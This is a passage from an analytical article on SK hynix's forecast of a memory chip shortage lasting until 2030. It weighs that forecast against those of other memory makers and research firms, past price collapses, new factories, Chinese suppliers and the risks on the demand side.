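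9to5Mac's guess that Apple has one of those agreements may be wrong, because Nam describes all 14 customers as cloud providers. But *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026), which closely follows the company's release, says only that the 14 include cloud providers, so Apple could still be one of them.

### How 2027 became 2030

In October 2025, SK hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027* (2025). In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK hynix's parent group, said a wafer shortage would last until 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (2026). Chey was talking about the capacity to process wafers, and thought the gap between supply and demand could exceed 20%, according to TrendForce.

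In July, SK hynix said only that the shortage would last a considerable time. In August, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, again gave the end of 2030 as the date, but added that nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026). The October forecast repeated a date first given seven months earlier.

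The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because in the first the company discussed only HBM and didn't say the shortage would end in 2027. But it now expects the shortage to last longer and affect more products. In October 2025 it acknowledged that demand was rising much faster than it had expected. That is a reason to take its current forecast seriously, but it also suggests the company's view can change quickly.

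The 2030 date seems to come mainly from construction times. Chey said extra wafer capacity takes at least four to five years, according to The Korea Times (2026), which means 2030 or 2031 if counted from March 2026. SK hynix built its newest factory, M15X in Cheongju, faster. It installed the first equipment in October 2025 after two years of construction, and expects to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. At that pace, a factory started in March 2026 would reach full capacity by mid-2029. A new site could take longer because it also needs power, water and roads.

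### What SK hynix gains from the forecast

SK hynix has a strong interest in forecasting a long shortage, because customers who expect four more years of it are more likely to sign long contracts, pay deposits and accept high prices. The company also sees its customers' purchase plans for several years ahead, which outside analysts don't, but it can't know whether those customers will earn enough from AI to carry the plans out.

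SK hynix's spending is a partial check on its forecast. The company plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and invest at least 40 trillion in capacity, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). That is a higher payout and less investment than one might expect from a company confident of scarcity, but much of the payout comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, and a shortage of clean rooms and tools probably limits its expansion more than a shortage of money does. It also plans to invest substantially more in 2027.

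권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that SK hynix will put up the shells of its new factories early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This is a sensible precaution in case its own forecast is wrong.

### What other companies and analysts expect

| Forecaster | Date | Product | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
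| SK hynix | October 2026 | Memory | Shortage through 2030 | Sells memory |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Memory | Shortage through 2028 | Sells memory |
| Micron | June 2026 | Memory | Shortage through 2027, relief unlikely before 2028 | Sells memory |
| Team Group | 2026 | Mainly DRAM modules | Worst until mid-2027 | Sells modules and gains when customers rush to buy |
| Lenovo | June 2026 | Memory | High prices could be normal beyond 2030 | Buys memory and has to justify its own prices |
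| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Memory | Gap narrows in 2027, possible market downturn in 2029 | Sells research |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | DRAM | Prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 | Sells research |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | Flash | Oversupply and falling prices in 2027 | Sells research |

Samsung's forecast, reported by 권, ends in 2028, two years before SK hynix's, although both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage. But Samsung may have chosen not to forecast any further. Micron's outlook in the table comes from Liu. More recently, The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut* reported that Micron's chief executive expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. This is weaker evidence because the report is second-hand and the site uses AI to help write its articles.

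Team Group's chief executive also sees "no downward trend in price whatsoever", according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*, though that already looks wrong for flash memory. Lenovo's warning is about prices, which could stay high even after customers can get all the memory they want.

Independent forecasters expect a shorter shortage. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects DRAM makers' expansion to narrow the gap between supply and demand significantly in 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*. TrendForce expects contract prices for all DRAM products to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, but only if growth in server shipments slows, according to すまほん!! (2026), in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*. Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*,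 presents TrendForce's forecast as a challenge to the memory makers' claims. Research firms have less to gain from a long shortage than memory makers do, but TrendForce has revised its forecasts a lot this year.

Memory would stay expensive for some time after prices started to fall. If DRAM prices followed TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 and then fell by 5% every quarter until the end of 2030, DRAM would still cost about three to five times as much then as in the third quarter of 2025. Prices would have to fall by 13–17% every quarter for three years to return to the "pre-AI pricing" that TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* mentions as a possibility.

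### Two earlier collapses

Memory prices have fallen that fast before. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip dropped from about $8 in September 2018 to less than $3 at the end of 2019. It fell again from about $4 in autumn 2021 to $1.30 two years later. SK hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019, and in 2023 it lost 7.7 trillion.

Both collapses followed the same sequence. High prices encouraged memory makers to expand and customers to build up inventory. Then demand weakened, and customers used their inventory instead of buying more while new capacity kept arriving. In 2018 the customers who stopped buying included the big cloud companies, which are again the main source of growth. In 2022 demand fell most sharply for PCs and phones, after the pandemic boom.

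If DRAM prices fell by two thirds, as they did in each of those collapses, they would still be about 1.7–2.3 times their level in the third quarter of 2025. With an 80% operating margin, SK hynix's costs are a fifth of its revenue, so it would still have a margin of about 40% after such a fall if its costs per bit stayed the same. Makers would therefore have little reason to cut output early in a downturn, and the extra supply could make the downturn worse.

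SK hynix argues that this cycle differs partly because demand now comes from a wider range of uses than in 2017–18. This argument was more convincing in October 2025 than it is now. The company itself expects PC and phone shipments to fall and AI infrastructure to make up the difference, so demand increasingly depends on one kind of customer.

Long-term agreements are a better argument for a lasting shortage. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that they are replacing boom and bust "for now". This autumn, some Chinese cloud companies cut only the server DRAM orders that their agreements didn't cover, which is limited evidence that the agreements hold. However, the agreements can't create demand, so prices could still fall sharply for the half of output that isn't under contract.

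In July, SK hynix argued that the risk of oversupply was limited because it was expanding only to meet confirmed demand, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. The risk stays limited only if its rivals are equally careful and customers buy what they committed to.

Kwak argues that makers increasingly design AI memory for a particular customer, so they will no longer stockpile standard chips that nobody has ordered. This is plausible for HBM, but phones and laptops still use standard DRAM. Customised memory could also be harder to resell if the customer cancels an order.

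HBM also creates a new risk, because a fall in demand for it would free a lot of wafer capacity. In the earlier example of a maker with 100 wafers, cutting HBM's share from 30 wafers to 20 would increase the supply for phones, laptops and other devices by a third, without a new factory. The shift to HBM caused much of the shortage, so reversing it could end the shortage sooner than construction times suggest.

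### New factories and Chinese memory

SK hynix's next large increase in capacity should come from its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, which it plans to start in 2027. Yongin and M17, another factory in Cheongju, will then add clean rooms in stages. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start its fifth Pyeongtaek plant in 2028. None of these factories will run at full capacity when it opens, so they are likely to ease the shortage more in 2028 and 2029 than in 2027.

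C.J. Muse, an analyst at the brokerage Cantor, told investors that delivery times for chipmaking equipment had stretched to one to two years and would limit new capacity. Muse sees this as protection against oversupply, but long delivery times can also cause oversupply, because tools ordered at the height of a shortage may arrive after demand has weakened. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors were already worried about this.

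Chinese makers could add supply sooner. YMTC had 14% of global flash shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK hynix, and TrendForce says it has become more flexible on price. CXMT could similarly add DRAM supply, though American export controls restrict the equipment it can buy. It could help phone makers without mastering HBM, because they lack ordinary DRAM.

Apple may be interested in buying Chinese memory. After reports that it was evaluating such chips, CEO John Ternus told *Time* that the shortage was a "serious crisis" and that Apple was exploring every way to secure parts (Kitson, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a "serious crisis"*). If Apple only bought chips that would otherwise have gone to Xiaomi, Xiaomi would face the shortage instead. Apple's orders would ease the overall shortage only if they led CXMT to expand.

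### How demand could fall short

Weaker phone sales alone are unlikely to end the DRAM shortage. IDC's forecasts imply that makers will ship about 137 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2026. Most of the missing phones will be cheap ones with about 4 gigabytes of DRAM, so the drop would probably free closer to 0.5 billion gigabytes. Even at 8.5 gigabytes per phone, it would free only about 1.2 billion. Making the HBM for Nvidia's forecast increase in accelerators would use capacity that could make nearly 2 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

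Double ordering could explain more of the overall DRAM shortage than of the HBM shortage. If customers have requested twice as much HBM as is available, half of those requests would have to be false for there to be no shortage. TrendForce estimates the overall DRAM shortage at only 1–2%, so slightly exaggerated orders could account for all of it.

Early requests can be especially unreliable. In October 2025, SK hynix said OpenAI had requested more than twice the world's HBM capacity for its Stargate data centres. The request was part of a letter of intent, which is a much weaker commitment than an order with a deposit.

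Growth in AI spending matters most in the long run. The table starts with supply and demand both at 100 in 2026. Supply then grows by 25% a year, about what SK hynix expects for 2027, and demand from everything except data centres stays flat. The data centres' starting shares of demand are illustrative.

| Data centres' share of DRAM in 2026 | Yearly growth in their demand | Total demand in 2030 | Supply in 2030 | Result |
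|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 270 | 244 | Supply 10% short |
| 50% | 40% | 242 | 244 | Roughly balanced |
| 60% | 30% | 211 | 244 | Surplus of 15% |

SK hynix's growth forecasts are therefore consistent with a shortage in 2030, but don't guarantee one. If data centre growth is 30% a year instead of 40%, the calculation gives a surplus instead of a serious shortage. The calculation is rough because the 40% forecast is for the whole infrastructure market, which may not grow at the same rate as its use of DRAM. Supply growth may also slow if HBM takes a larger share of wafers.

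A cut in spending could start with smaller AI clouds, which rely more on borrowing. Kim Yong-kwan, a Samsung executive, said in November that these companies make up only about 8% of the market, so their financial problems shouldn't threaten the industry's growth. But if they account for 8% of DRAM demand and halve their purchases, demand would fall by 4%, more than the shortage TrendForce estimates. Larger cloud companies might buy the memory that the smaller ones gave up, as North American companies bought the server DRAM that Chinese companies no longer wanted.

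Delays in building data centres could have a similar effect even if nobody cancels a project, because companies have less reason to order more chips when they lack the electricity to run the ones they have. Elon Musk warned in November that such delays could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital.

### What the fall in share prices means

Investors seem to doubt that the boom will last until 2030. SK hynix's shares rose by almost 11% on the day of its results, but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall in AI-related shares to fears that bottlenecks in data centre construction and worries about returns will slow spending.

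SK hynix's shares traded at 3.1 times the profit that analysts expected for 2027. If the company earned that profit every year from 2027 to 2030, its total earnings over those four years would exceed its market value by almost 30%. Investors must therefore expect profits to fall well before 2030, or consider them too risky to pay much for.

The fall in the shares is evidence of investors' expectations for profits, but only weak evidence of how much memory is available. Phone makers faced the same shortage in October as before the fall. Profits could also drop during a shortage if memory prices fell from their current level or costs rose.

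Lower share prices could even prolong the shortage by making expansion harder to finance. SK hynix dropped plans to list Solidigm, its American flash business, partly because semiconductor shares had fallen. The listing would have helped pay for more production. SK hynix can fund Solidigm itself because it has 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt, but a smaller memory maker might have to delay a factory.
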